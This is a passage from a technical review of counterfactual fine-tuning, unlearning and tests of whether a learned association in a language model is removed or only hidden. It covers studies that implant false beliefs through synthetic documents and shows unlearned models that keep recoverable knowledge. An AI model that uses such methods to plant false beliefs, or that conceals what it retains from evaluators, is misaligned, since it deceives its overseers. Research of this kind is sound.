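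These rates probably overstate the models' performance, because one blunt sentence just before the question is hard to overlook. According to Jeripity Venkata, models in Longpre and colleagues' study gave their remembered answer about 47% of the time when a name had changed but the rest of the passage still fitted the original. In a later study, models followed fluent, newly written passages about 96% of the time. A builder should therefore test how the model handles conflicts in passages like those it will receive, including conflicts about famous subjects, before deciding that it needs replaced-answer training.

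### Judging a conclusion by memory

Remembered facts can also affect a model's judgment of whether one statement follows from another. For example, "George Bush is a politician from Texas" does not follow from "George Bush lives in Texas", but a model may accept the inference because it remembers the conclusion as true. *Neutralizing Bias in LLM Reasoning using Entailment Graphs* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls this attestation bias and uses counterfactual inference data to reduce it.

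The researchers began with a collection of news articles from different outlets describing the same events. A parser extracted relations between pairs of names, such as a person and a place. Relations that tended to link the same names became candidates for an inference rule, such as "if X was assassinated in Y, then X died in Y". The researchers extracted 5,500 valid rules this way and made 5,500 invalid ones by replacing a relation with another that links the same types of name.

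They then filled the rules with random names of the right type. One example was "If Steve Jobs was assassinated in London, then Steve Jobs died in London". Both statements are false, but the inference is valid, so the correct answer is "true". The method needs no human labels, and because the names are random, remembering facts about the people doesn't help a model answer.

The researchers fine-tuned four models on these 11,000 examples for 12 passes, using LoRA. To measure the bias, they took real inference problems from a dataset called Levy/Holt and replaced the relation in each premise with a random one. Nearly all the resulting inferences are invalid, although a manual check in earlier work found that 9.6% were valid by accident. They also asked each model whether it thought the conclusion was true on its own. The bias score is

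P(accepts the inference | remembers the conclusion as true) − P(accepts the inference | does not)

If a model accepts 60% of the invalid inferences whose conclusions it remembers and 35% of the others, its score is the difference, 25 points. The table compares the original models, the same models after fine-tuning, and the original models given a prompt that showed them how to reason step by step.

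| Model | Original | Step-by-step prompt | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 26.0 | 15.1 | 7.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 33.0 | 22.6 | 13.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.1 | 13.9 | 6.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 19.2 | 16.0 | 8.3 |

Fine-tuning reduced the bias by more than half in every model. The largest model needed more data. With 2,000 examples, its score fell only from 19.2 to 18.6, while Llama-3-8B's fell from 23.1 to 14.0. With 18,000 examples, the largest model scored 5.8 and Llama-3-8B scored 4.9.

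The score is the difference between two error rates, so a model that judges inferences poorly can still have a low score if both rates are high. After fine-tuning, every model still accepted at least 39% of the invalid inferences whose conclusions it remembered as true. A builder should report both error rates as well as the difference between them.

Cheng and colleagues also tested whether the models had become better at inference. They replaced the names in Levy/Holt with others of the same type, using rare names in one version and common names in another. These replacements leave the correct answers unchanged. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve before and after fine-tuning, where 100 is perfect.

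| Model | Original names | Rare names | Common names |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 69.3 → 71.5 | 66.2 → 67.4 | 61.0 → 68.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 69.8 → 72.8 | 61.3 → 71.2 | 60.0 → 72.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 66.9 → 73.7 | 61.8 → 71.3 | 59.1 → 71.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 77.4 → 77.5 | 72.0 → 76.1 | 69.6 → 76.7 |

The results for common names are the most informative because a model knows more about famous people and places, so a false statement about them is more likely to conflict with its memory. Before fine-tuning, every model did worse with common names than with rare ones. Afterwards, the difference almost vanished or slightly reversed. Better inference alone should raise both scores and leave the difference in place, so the change is good evidence that memory had less influence.

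The gains were smaller on SNLI, which seldom names real people. All four models improved by 1.7 to 3.0 points on SNLI sentences with the objects and people replaced. On the original sentences, two models improved slightly and two got slightly worse.

The researchers trained control models on the same prompts with shuffled relations, and their performance fell to about chance, which shows that the models had learned from the content of the rules and not just from the format. But they did not train a control model on the same rules filled with true statements, so some of the improvement may have come from practising inference, regardless of which names the examples contained. The training examples also closely resembled Levy/Holt, with one relation between two names in each statement.

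The training data also cover only part of the problem. Because the names are random, the model remembers few of the conclusions as true. The valid examples train it to accept conclusions that conflict with what it remembers, but hardly any examples penalise it for accepting a remembered conclusion that the premises don't support. The bias score measures this second error, so the training seems to have generalised to it. A developer could target the error directly by adding examples whose conclusions are true but don't follow from the premises, such as the one about George Bush.

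### When the task needs memory too

Cheng and colleagues' task never requires a remembered fact, since the premise contains everything relevant. Many real questions require both a premise and remembered facts. *LLMs Struggle to Perform Counterfactual Reasoning with Parametric Knowledge* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) gives the example "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" To answer, the model has to set aside its memory that Paris is in France but use its memory that the tower is in Paris.

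A model given the premise that Paris is in Italy can fail by ignoring it and answering that Paris is in France. It can also fail by applying the premise to unrelated questions, for example by saying that Big Ben is in Italy too. Average accuracy can hide both failures. If the premise is relevant to half the questions and irrelevant to the other half, a model that always ignores it and a model that always applies it could each score 50%.

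The researchers gave GPT-4o a premise that repeated, extended or contradicted what it had learned, or was irrelevant, and asked whether one thing causes another. They then fine-tuned it on 160 examples with worked explanations. Guessing would score 50%. The figures in the table are approximate.

| Premise | Step-by-step prompt | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats what the model knows | 95% | nearly 100% |
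| Adds something new | 80% | 85% |
| Contradicts what it knows | 50% | 75% |
| Is irrelevant to the question | 75% | 90% |

Fine-tuning on very little data raised accuracy on contradictory premises from chance (50%) to about 75%. Yamin and colleagues call the gains marginal, which understates them. Some of the questions are also debatable. One gives the premise that excessive rain causes deserts to expand and asks whether excessive rain promotes the growth of cactuses, which even a careful reader might hesitate to answer.

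The stronger evidence of harm comes from a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, trained from scratch on an invented set of linked facts. It answered over 99% of two-step questions correctly before it was fine-tuned on counterfactual premises. Equal numbers of these premises affected the first step, the second step, and neither step. Accuracy soon became high on questions where the premise mattered but stayed poor where it was irrelevant. The model had learned to override its memory whenever a premise was present, even though the balanced data penalised this.

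The model had difficulty learning when to override a fact, and this happened across a range of learning rates. The unfamiliar wording of the prompts was not the cause, since the model answered questions with irrelevant premises almost perfectly when the researchers fine-tuned it only on those.

Larger models do not always fail this way. GPT-4o improved on irrelevant premises, while the smaller Llama 3.1 8B got worse. Aharoni and colleagues' 11-billion-parameter model learned to reject random passages almost every time, and its answers from memory were 30.2% accurate, about the same as the 27.7% for a model trained to answer without passages. But on questions whose answers had not appeared in the fine-tuning data, the two models scored 7.1% and 9.8% respectively, so much of their apparent recall was repetition of answers from fine-tuning.

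The two lines of work are therefore compatible. Fine-tuning on counterfactuals can make a model rely on the premise when the premise is all it needs. Teaching it to replace one fact and keep using the others is harder, and requires a dataset with both irrelevant and contradictory premises. The number of examples may matter too. Llama-3-70B hardly changed after 2,000 of Cheng and colleagues' examples, so results from the 160 examples used on GPT-4o are a poor guide to what a larger dataset would do.

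### Memory in reading and reasoning

Familiarity with a document's subject helps a model answer questions about the document, even when the document contains everything needed to answer them. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics and wrote 12 questions about each. They then made ten fictitious versions of each article by replacing the people, places, dates and numbers. They used rules to keep the content consistent. For example, if 14 casualties comprised 9 injured and 5 dead, the new numbers also had to add up.

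The researchers tested nine models on both versions. On reasoning questions whose answer changed with the replacements, every model did worse on the fictitious articles, by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points. The drops tended to be largest on questions that needed inference rather than arithmetic or dates, and reached 15.7 points for one small model. On reasoning questions whose answer stayed the same, only three models did significantly worse.

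The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 95.7% on the real articles and 92.3% on the fictitious ones across all questions, so its error rate was about 1.8 times as high on the fictitious articles (7.7% versus 4.3%). More reasoning did not close the gap in GPT-OSS-20B, which was 3.1 points at low reasoning effort and 4.4 at high effort.

These drops could occur without memory overruling the text. On a real article, memory and text agree, so a model that misreads a sentence may still remember the right answer. Fictitious articles remove that help, and they may also be harder because models have not been trained on the invented names.

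The wrong answers support this reading. If models had been answering from memory, their errors on the fictitious articles should often have matched the real answers, but Tighidet and colleagues found that only 1.0% to 3.2% of errors on reasoning questions did. This test may still miss much of the problem that replaced-answer training addresses. When every name in an article on the Apollo programme is changed, the question contains no cue for what the model learned about Apollo, whereas a label-flipping pair would keep that cue.

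Partly fictitious articles come closer to that case. The researchers replaced a growing share of the names and numbers at random. Accuracy fell until about half were fictitious, then partly recovered as the rest were replaced. Tighidet and colleagues attribute the low point to conflict between the text and the model's memory, because a half-altered article contains false statements about things the model still recognises. A builder who tests only on wholly fictitious articles could therefore underestimate the influence of memory. Partly and wholly fictitious articles both belong in the test set, along with the originals.

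### Making a model stop giving a fact

To make a model stop producing a fact, training has to change its answer when no passage is present. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich tried this in 2023 on a Llama 2 model, using the Harry Potter books. Their training targets replaced the model's usual completions about the books with generic ones. For example, the target after "Harry's best friend at school is" might become "Jack" instead of "Ron".

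They found these replacements partly by training a copy of the model further on the books, which raised its scores for words specific to them. They then calculated

generic score = original score − α · max(0, copy's score − original score)

for every possible next word, where α sets the strength of the correction. A word that became more likely after extra training on the books, such as "Ron", loses some of its score. A word that did not, such as "Jack", keeps its score and may now come first. The researchers also replaced distinctive names in the text with ordinary ones and recorded what the original model predicted next. Finally, they fine-tuned the original model on the text of the books with the generic predictions as targets.

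The resulting model no longer completed prompts about the Harry Potter books as someone who had read them would. In 2024, Lynch and colleagues tested it more widely in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*. It still seemed unfamiliar with the books on the original kind of test, but it answered questions about them roughly as well as it had before the training. Other ways of prompting also extracted more knowledge than a model ignorant of the books should have had, and the training had damaged its knowledge of related subjects. The model had evidently learned to continue passages differently but could still use the same facts to answer questions.

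Another drawback of generic replacements is that they teach the model to give a wrong answer. Training it to decline would avoid that, but a model can also decline without having forgotten the fact. When given an empty passage, Aharoni and colleagues' two-answer model always gave "unanswerable" as its passage answer, but its memory answer in the same outputs was correct 31.1% of the time.

A developer who wants a model to stop producing a fact should test the model with direct questions, multiple-choice questions, text completion and tasks that require the fact without naming it. Replaced-answer pairs are the wrong training data for this purpose, even if the model scores well on them.

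### Teaching falsehoods by accident

Replaced-answer passages contain false statements, often about real people, and a model might learn them. A model trained on an article that names Daniel Cho as a company's chief executive may later give his name when no article is present. Cheng and colleagues' examples pose a similar risk because they contain thousands of invented claims about real names. Each claim follows the word "if", which may reduce the risk, but the researchers did not check whether the models treated any of the claims as true after training.

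Warning labels are not a reliable protection. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on synthetic documents to teach it false claims, then tested whether it answered as though the claims were true. The claims ranged from plausible ones, such as a golfer having turned down a move to another tour, to absurd ones, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

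In one experiment, the researchers began each document with a warning. The mildest version said that the document was false, another said that it was fake and came from "Makebelievistan", and the longest explained which parts were untrue. The warnings affected uptake of only the absurd claims, not the plausible ones. The results were similar when they put warnings in synthetic conversations instead of documents.

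This is a problem for replaced-answer training, because a good replacement is meant to be plausible. A new chief executive with an ordinary name is much closer to the golfer's decision than to a new law of gravity.

An instruction to pretend worked better. When the researchers summarised the false claim in a system prompt, told the model to pretend it was true, and trained on conversations, the model did not take up any of the claims. The same instruction at the top of a document stopped uptake of the absurd claims but only weakened uptake of the others, and this weakening was clear on only one of the harder tests. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the instruction led the model to learn the claims as part of a role, so its ordinary answers did not change. They did not test that explanation directly.

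These experiments repeated each claim far more often than a typical replaced-answer dataset does. They usually used 40,000 documents about a single claim, and models typically began to learn it at somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. A replaced-answer dataset may state each falsehood in one passage, which the model sees a few times, so the model is much less likely to learn any one falsehood. But the dataset may contain tens of thousands of them, and a model that learned 0.5% of 30,000 replaced answers would have learned 150 new errors.

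Builders can reduce the risk by applying the loss only to the answer, not to the passage. Slocum and colleagues found that models took up false claims less when trained only on the assistant's replies than when also trained on the user's messages. The protection was partial because the replies repeated the claims. In replaced-answer training, the target is often just a name, which conveys little without the passage and question.

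The builder could also invent the people and companies, not just the answers, so that the dataset contains no false claims about real ones. But then the model has no memory to override, so the examples can't teach it what to do when a passage conflicts with what it remembers. The builder could use invented names to teach careful reading and keep a smaller number of altered real passages to teach the model how to handle conflicts.

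After training, the builder should also ask the questions without their passages to check whether the model has learned the replacement answers. A model may name Daniel Cho by chance. To estimate how often this happens, the builder can set aside a second name of the same type for each question and never pair it with that question in training. If the model gives the trained replacement in 40 of 2,000 answers and the unused name in 5, training probably caused about 35 of the 40.

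### Marking when the passage should win

If a marker appears whenever the passage should override memory, a model might learn to follow the passage in those cases without changing its other answers. The marker could be an instruction, such as "Answer only from the article", or a tag around the text.

Current models already follow an instruction to use a passage more reliably than an instruction to ignore it. Jeripity Venkata gave five models a false sentence with one of two instructions. The models followed the sentence nearly every time when told to answer only from the document. When told to use their own knowledge, they still followed it in 6% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. A builder therefore needs to train and test both instructions.

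Yamin and colleagues mixed counterfactual examples into the pre-training data of their small transformer, either unmarked or preceded by a special token. Both versions of the model learned to handle relevant and irrelevant premises well, which fine-tuning had failed to achieve, and the version trained with the token learned faster. But even with the token, the model learned ordinary facts more slowly than it did without the counterfactual examples.

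*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) extends the idea by fine-tuning a model to treat any fact inside a special tag as something it already knows. Each training document began with its own false fact in the tag. On some tests, the models came close to those fine-tuned separately on each fact, and the effect kept growing with the number of facts in the training data. A model can therefore learn a general rule about what a mark such as this tag means, which replaced-answer training needs. But this training was meant to make false facts more convincing, so the result is not evidence that a tag keeps them out of the model's other answers.

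Marking documents can also hide what a model has learned from them without preventing the learning. Slocum and colleagues put a tag at the start of their synthetic documents, excluded it from the loss, and added an equal amount of ordinary web text. The false claims then came up less often in unrelated conversations, but the model's answers still treated them as true when it was asked about them. A developer who read only ordinary conversations might think the tag had kept the model from learning the claims.

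The table shows training examples based on these results, about the invented company from earlier. Its real chief executive is Marta Ruiz.

| Prompt | Target answer |
|---|---|
| Instruction to use the article; real article | Marta Ruiz |
| Instruction to use the article; article altered to name Daniel Cho | Daniel Cho |
| Instruction to use the article; article about something else | The article does not say |
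| Instruction to use own knowledge; altered article | Marta Ruiz |
| Question alone | Marta Ruiz |

The last two rows are meant to stop the model from following every passage and to preserve the true answer. They should include only facts that the model already gave correctly before training, for the same reason that Wei and colleagues removed claims their models misjudged. The instructions should vary in wording, and some questions should appear only without an article, so the builder can check whether the model retains facts outside the altered passages.

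None of these published experiments tests the whole combination. The evidence for the parts comes from different models and tasks, and the most encouraging result, on pretending, comes from conversations about one claim at a time. A reasonable approach is to start with a small dataset, ask the questions without their articles after training, and enlarge the dataset only if the replaced answers do not appear.

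## Testing whether the association is gone or only hidden

A model that passes the test it was trained to pass may still use the association on other inputs, in other tasks or after further training. The table lists seven tests, from weakest to strongest, and what each result shows.

| Test | What a pass shows | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs from the same generator | The model learned more than the training pairs themselves | Training failed even on familiar material |
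| Pairs from another generator, or written by hand | The effect does not depend on one generator's habits | The model may have learned source artefacts |
| Natural counterexamples, such as real negative reviews of romances | The effect extends to real inputs | The model still uses the cue, or these inputs are harder for another reason |
| Tasks that use the association indirectly | The effect is not limited to the trained question | The model changed its answers to only one kind of question |
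| Sustained questioning | The new answer survives doubt and argument | Pressure can bring the old answer back |
| Internal measurements | The activations examined show no sign that the model uses the association | Information remains, which the model may or may not use |
| Relearning | The association returns no faster than a new one would form | The training probably hid the association without removing it |

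The seven tests can show that the association is suppressed under a wider range of conditions, but they can't prove that it is gone, because a model that passes all of them may still hold it in a form that none of them detects. The later tests also don't replace the earlier ones, since a model could resist relearning the association and still misjudge real reviews.

### Pairs and real examples

Held-out pairs from the training generator give the most favourable result, so a high flip rate on them means that the training failed. A low flip rate is less conclusive. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no flips in n independent pairs is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 300 pairs, this chance is 5% when

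(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, or p ≈ 0.01

If the verdict flips in none of 300 pairs, the true flip rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, about 10,000 verdicts in a million reviews that contain the cue would depend on it. The upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of pairs, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 pairs without a flip.

The pairs also have to be independent. A builder might make 300 pairs by rewriting each of 30 reviews ten times. If the model tends to respond alike to all ten versions of a review, the test gives little more information than 30 independent pairs would, and the bound for that many is about 10%.

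Testing on pairs written by people or a different language model shows whether the result depends on patterns specific to the first generator. The builder should also run the original model on both sets. If the original model flips equally often on both but the fine-tuned model flips more often on the new pairs, the fine-tuned model probably learned something specific to the first generator. If both models flip more often on the new pairs, those pairs may just be harder.

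Real counterexamples contain no traces of editing, but they are scarce. If 5% of romantic reviews are negative, finding 300 negative ones requires about 6,000 romantic reviews. The negative romantic reviews may also differ from other negative reviews in ways besides genre. Swapping the genre words in the reviews that the model gets wrong helps show whether genre caused the errors.

Averages over any of these sets can hide an association. *Towards Reliable Testing of Machine Unlearning* (Mazhar and Galhotra, 2026) describes three ways standard checks can miss remaining influence. The influence can pass through a proxy, as when a model stops using "romantic" but still uses "wedding". It can cancel out, as when the cue raises the probability of "positive" by ten points for comedies and lowers it by ten for war films. It can also affect only a small subgroup. The paper's results are a proof of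 concept, but the builder can easily report the average size of the shifts regardless of direction and break the test results down by topic.

### Indirect tasks and sustained questioning

Training can change how a model answers one kind of question without changing its other behaviour. For example, a model trained to forget Harry Potter could still answer questions about the books. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum et al., October 2025) includes useful tests for this. The researchers were teaching models false facts, so passing their tests means that the new fact has replaced the old one.

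One study tested ways to make a model treat a false claim as true, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. It compared synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains the model on synthetic documents, with a system prompt that asserted the claim and with mechanistic editing, which directly alters the weights that store a fact.

Generality was tested with tasks in which the false claim mattered indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven, describing safety procedures for a commercial bakery or estimating the bakery's maintenance budget. Models trained on documents and models given a prompt both used the false claims widely in these tasks, although neither did so reliably in practical tasks when the claim was absurd. Edited models often failed to use the claims.

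To test robustness, the researchers told each model that its training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles. They also asked it to find errors in a passage that asserted the claim, and had another model argue against the claim over four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim, while models trained on documents usually kept it, although the two methods had looked similar on the indirect tasks.

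Claims that contradicted basic world knowledge remained fragile even after training on documents. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it. Associations learned from large amounts of pre-training text may be similarly hard to displace, though these experiments tested isolated facts, not stereotypes or surface cues.

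*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* trains a model to accept any fact in a special tag, and counts a response as a success only if the model acts on the fact without citing the prompt. On simple questions, the success rate for facts outside the training data rose from 9% before training to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

These beliefs were weaker when users challenged them. After two challenges, the model kept to the false fact in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. Models trained separately on documents about each fact kept to it more often. A further stage of reinforcement learning raised the 47% to 55%, but the researchers say the measure is harder to trust here because the training rewarded the model for not mentioning the prompt, which was part of the measure of success.

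If the training loss penalises different answers within a real and counterfactual pair, a low flip rate on similar pairs is no longer independent evidence that the association is gone. The builder then needs a test that the training did not directly optimise, such as a task that measures the association indirectly.

Sustained questioning also needs a control, because some models give up correct answers whenever a user objects. If a model withdraws 30% of its correct verdicts on both romances and crime films after two challenges, the result is evidence of general sycophancy and doesn't show whether the genre association remains.

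Indirect tests can find unexpected damage too. Models trained on documents about a single false fact became more likely to rate invented things as real. The average probability they gave that items such as orrenite, a made-up mineral, were real rose from 0.8% before training to 34% after. Developers who train on many invented passages could run a similar check.

### What probes can show

Output tests cover only the prompts that somebody tries, so researchers also examine models' internal activations. In 2019, Gonen and Goldberg studied word vectors (lists of numbers that represent words) that other researchers had adjusted to reduce gender bias. Words with similar gender stereotypes still clustered together, and a simple classifier could recover the original bias from the vectors.

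Kirichenko and colleagues found in 2022 that image classifiers that rely on a misleading background can still encode the object in front of it. Retraining only the last layer on data where the background doesn't predict the label was often enough to make the classifiers use the object. The earlier layers don't change, so information about the background also remains available.

Studies of unlearning report similar results. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) reports that a model can pass the usual output tests while much of the information it was meant to forget remains recoverable from its activations. The unlearned model differed from one retrained without the data by more than retrained models ordinarily differ from each other. However, *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026), which compares output accuracy with probe accuracy in image classifiers, reports that one family of methods also removed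 the information from the features of vision transformers.

The main objection to this evidence is that a model may not use the information a probe recovers. The objection is especially strong for a visible cue, such as the word "romantic" in a review. Any model that reads the review properly will probably represent that word, so a probe for genre would succeed even on a perfect classifier. The probe does not measure the association, which is the link from the genre to the verdict.

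Testing for use requires an intervention. In amnesic probing, a method that Elazar and colleagues introduced, researchers delete a property from the activations and check whether the model's output changes. In the simplest version, a probe finds a direction w, scaled to length 1, that indicates the property. The edited activation is

h′ = h − (h · w)·w

where h is the original activation and h · w measures how far it points in that direction. Other directions may carry the same property, so the procedure repeats until a linear probe can no longer recover it. Deleting the same number of random directions provides a control, because any deletion does some damage. If deleting genre changes many more verdicts than the control does, the model was probably using genre. Elazar and colleagues found that how easily a probe could recover a property did not predict how much the model's performance depended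 on it.

The deleted directions may carry tone as well as genre, so a change in the verdict may not be due to genre alone. If deleting them doesn't change the verdict, the model may still use genre in a nonlinear form or in another layer. Deeb and Roger (2024) note in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that linear probes performed poorly on models treated with the unlearning method RMU, even though prompts could still extract the information.

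Slocum and colleagues showed how much the choice of probe matters. They first trained a probe to separate ordinary true and false statements, then applied it to the false claims they had taught the models. For most claims, it classified the false version as true and the original fact as false. It did the same for prompted models, although those models often dropped the claims under questioning. Anyone who used only this probe would have overestimated how firmly the prompted models held the claims.

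A stricter probe gave a different result. The researchers taught a smaller model 20 false and 20 true facts, then trained probes to separate true from false on every subject except the one being tested. These probes detected most of the false claims, but missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

A probe can separate the false claims from true ones even if the model believes both. The synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and the probe may have picked up traces of that style. The researchers included true facts taught in the same way to control for this, but they could not rule out every trace of style. Narrow fine-tuning also leaves readable traces in activations, so a probe can detect that training took place without detecting what the model now believes.

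*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* uses a Jacobian lens, a tool that translates a layer's activations into the words they make more likely. The researchers counted how many of the ten most likely words were ones such as "false" and "mistaken". When the original model had just read a fact in the tag, the average count was 0.534 if the fact was false and 0.007 if it was true. After training, the counts were 0.013 for false facts and 0.010 for true ones, so the lens showed almost no difference.

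That is some evidence that the model did not internally represent the facts as false. It still failed to maintain them in about half of the conversations where they were challenged, and the count did not predict which facts it would maintain. Training also lowered the count for false statements outside the tag, from 1.74 to about 0.3, so part of the change may reflect a general shift in how the model represents false statements in its prompt.

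### Comparing models by the path between them

Earlier work compares whole models instead of activations. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana and colleagues define a model's mechanism by the input changes it is invariant to, meaning changes that do not increase its loss. Two models have the same mechanism if they are invariant to the same changes. For example, a classifier that ignores the box in a photograph has a different mechanism from one that ignores everything except the box.

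If a mechanism is defined only by how a model responds to the changes under test, a new mechanism may mean that the association has been suppressed rather than removed. The model could have learned the right invariances while still holding the association somewhere in its weights.

The researchers then looked for a sign of different mechanisms in the weights themselves. They blended two models with weights θ₁ and θ₂:

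θ(t) = (1 − t)·θ₁ + t·θ₂

As t goes from 0 to 1, the first model gradually turns into the second. If the loss along the way rises above a straight line between the two models' losses, there is a barrier. They conjecture that if a barrier remains after equivalent neurons are matched up, the models use different mechanisms. They proved this for a small network in a simplified setting and supported it with experiments on larger image classifiers. However, models with different mechanisms can sometimes have no barrier between them.

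The test helps explain why ordinary fine-tuning left the classifiers relying on the box. With a small or medium learning rate, there was no barrier between the original and fine-tuned models, and both responded to the box in similar ways. With a large learning rate, a barrier appeared and the fine-tuned model ignored the box. However, a large learning rate can also destroy useful features, which removes much of the benefit of starting from a trained model.

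Their alternative, connectivity-based fine-tuning, creates a barrier deliberately. Its loss has three parts:

L = L_clean + |1 − L_path| + (1/K)·Σ‖r_cue,k − r_clean,k‖²

L_clean is the ordinary loss on images without the cue. L_path is the loss on images with the cue, measured at a random point between the current and original models. The second term pushes L_path towards 1, which moves the model away from its old mechanism. For each of the K classes, the third term pulls the average features with and without the cue closer together, which steers the model towards a mechanism that ignores the cue. The method needs images with and without the cue, but they don't have to be paired.

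The table compares the methods on classifiers whose original training data had the box in 60% of images. A classifier that ignored the box would have the same accuracy in the first three columns and about 10% in the last, which is the accuracy of guessing.

| Method | No box | Usual box | Box in random position | Photograph replaced, box kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, medium learning rate | 75.7% | 98.4% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
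| Retraining the last layer | 71.6% | 95.1% | 36.3% | 57.1% |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 74.1% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 8.8% |

Connectivity-based fine-tuning nearly eliminated reliance on the box here. It worked less well on a harder dataset with 100 classes, where the box's colour and position together indicated the class. When 90% of the original training images had contained the box, the fine-tuned model scored 28.5% on images without it and 72.9% on images with it. When the researchers replaced the photograph but kept the box, the model still predicted the class the box indicated 46.0% of the time. All the cues were artificial, so the method's value for real photographs or text is uncertain.

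Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) used the same kind of path for text models in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*. They studied BERT models fine-tuned on MNLI that differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the last layer. The models did about equally well on MNLI but differed widely on the HANS examples that expose reliance on shared words. Loss stayed low along paths between the five best models on those examples, and along paths between the five worst, but it rose along paths from one group to the other.

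The barriers appeared in the loss on ordinary MNLI data, so the method could separate the groups without any HANS examples. The better group still tended to use a shortcut, relying on shared grammatical phrases instead of shared words. Models well inside one group became more firmly part of it as training continued. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the two groups differ mainly in BERT's later layers. Two runs of the same training can produce different associations, so builders have to test the particular model they will deploy.

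Later studies of language models give reasons not to use paths as a final test. In *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, Cheng and Amiri (2026) joined pairs of unlearned models by curved paths. Along one path, scores for forgetting and retained knowledge barely changed, while a measure of privacy leakage ranged from −100 to +100, where zero is best. *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks* (2025) describes two models with almost no barrier between them, one trained to forget a full dataset and the other trained on only a small part of it. The second may still be less robust to later fine-tuning.

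A barrier indicates that the model has changed, but label-flipping and label-preserving pairs give more direct evidence of what changed. The path test is therefore more useful for studying why training failed than for deciding whether a model is ready.

### Relearning

A relearning test trains a model a little more and measures how much of the suppressed association returns. Most of the evidence comes from attempts to make language models forget facts. None of the studies below fine-tuned on counterfactual pairs, so their results show what can happen after suppression but not how often it happens with this method.

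Interpreting relearning is difficult because a model may regain an answer quickly either because it still held the answer or because the new training taught it again. Deeb and Roger designed their experiment to separate these explanations. They begin with a strict definition of removal:

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Y is the answer to a question, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, and U(θ) is the model's weights after unlearning. I is the mutual information between them, which is zero if the weights contain no information about the answer. Nobody can calculate this directly for a large model, so the researchers estimated it by retraining.

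They made a model forget a collection of unrelated facts, then retrained it on four-fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. Learning when one event happened should not reveal when another did, so correct answers to the remaining questions must come mainly from what the model still held. Their measure was

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

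The main experiments applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B. One method, the closest of the three to replaced-answer training, trained the model on incorrect answers. When unlearning did little harm to the model's other knowledge, the recovery rate for facts learned in pre-training was at least 88% with every method.

The recovery rate does not correct for lucky guesses. If the original model scored 60% on four-option questions, a model that knew nothing would score about 25% by guessing, which is a recovery rate of about 42%. A rate of 88% is well above that, so most of the information evidently survived.

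Results differed for invented birthdays that the researchers had first taught the model by fine-tuning. Recovery was below 35% for two of the methods, including training on incorrect answers. A model that had never learned the birthdays scored at most 31.2% after the same retraining, so the two methods may have removed most of the information. Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge added by fine-tuning is more superficial and easier to reverse, but they had only one such dataset. Testing a method on an association planted by fine-tuning may therefore overstate how well it would work on one from pre-training.

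To check that the test could detect hidden knowledge, they also built a model that held birthdays in its early layers but answered only 35% of the questions about them correctly. Retraining it on other birthdays raised this to 83%. A low recovery rate still doesn't prove that the knowledge was removed, because a model might hide each fact in a different way, so uncovering some would not uncover the rest.

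This design is harder to apply to a single rule such as "romantic means praise", because reviews that follow the rule would teach it to any model. The builder therefore needs to give the same extra training to a comparison model that never had the association, such as one trained from the start on balanced data. If the fine-tuned model learns the rule faster than the comparison model, that suggests it had kept the association. If the fine-tuning suppressed many unrelated associations, the builder can also restore some of them and test whether the others return.

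Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that even training on unrelated data could restore performance almost completely after two unlearning methods. They also found that rephrasing questions or adding a few examples to the prompt could raise accuracy more than tenfold without retraining. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning, varies the new data from closely related text to meaningless filler. All of it had some effect, but data that overlapped more with the forgotten material restored more. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes such failures to syntax, so new text with familiar sentence patterns may be a risk even when its subject is different.

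Some newer methods make relearning harder. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports that, with enough unlearning steps, accuracy on forgotten questions stayed at 3% after later fine-tuning. In a harder test, the researchers retrained the model on two of five forgotten topics. Accuracy on the other three was 5% after 200 steps and 15% after 1,000. *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (2025) also reports that adding an objective that encourages invariance made relearning harder. These results show that forgotten knowledge is not always easy to recover, though each paper tested its own method.

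Even if the association returns more slowly, it may not be gone. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) proposes a method that resisted relearning better than several alternatives, but not as well as retraining a model without the data. The builder should therefore compare the fine-tuned model with one that never had the association, as well as with models trained by other methods.

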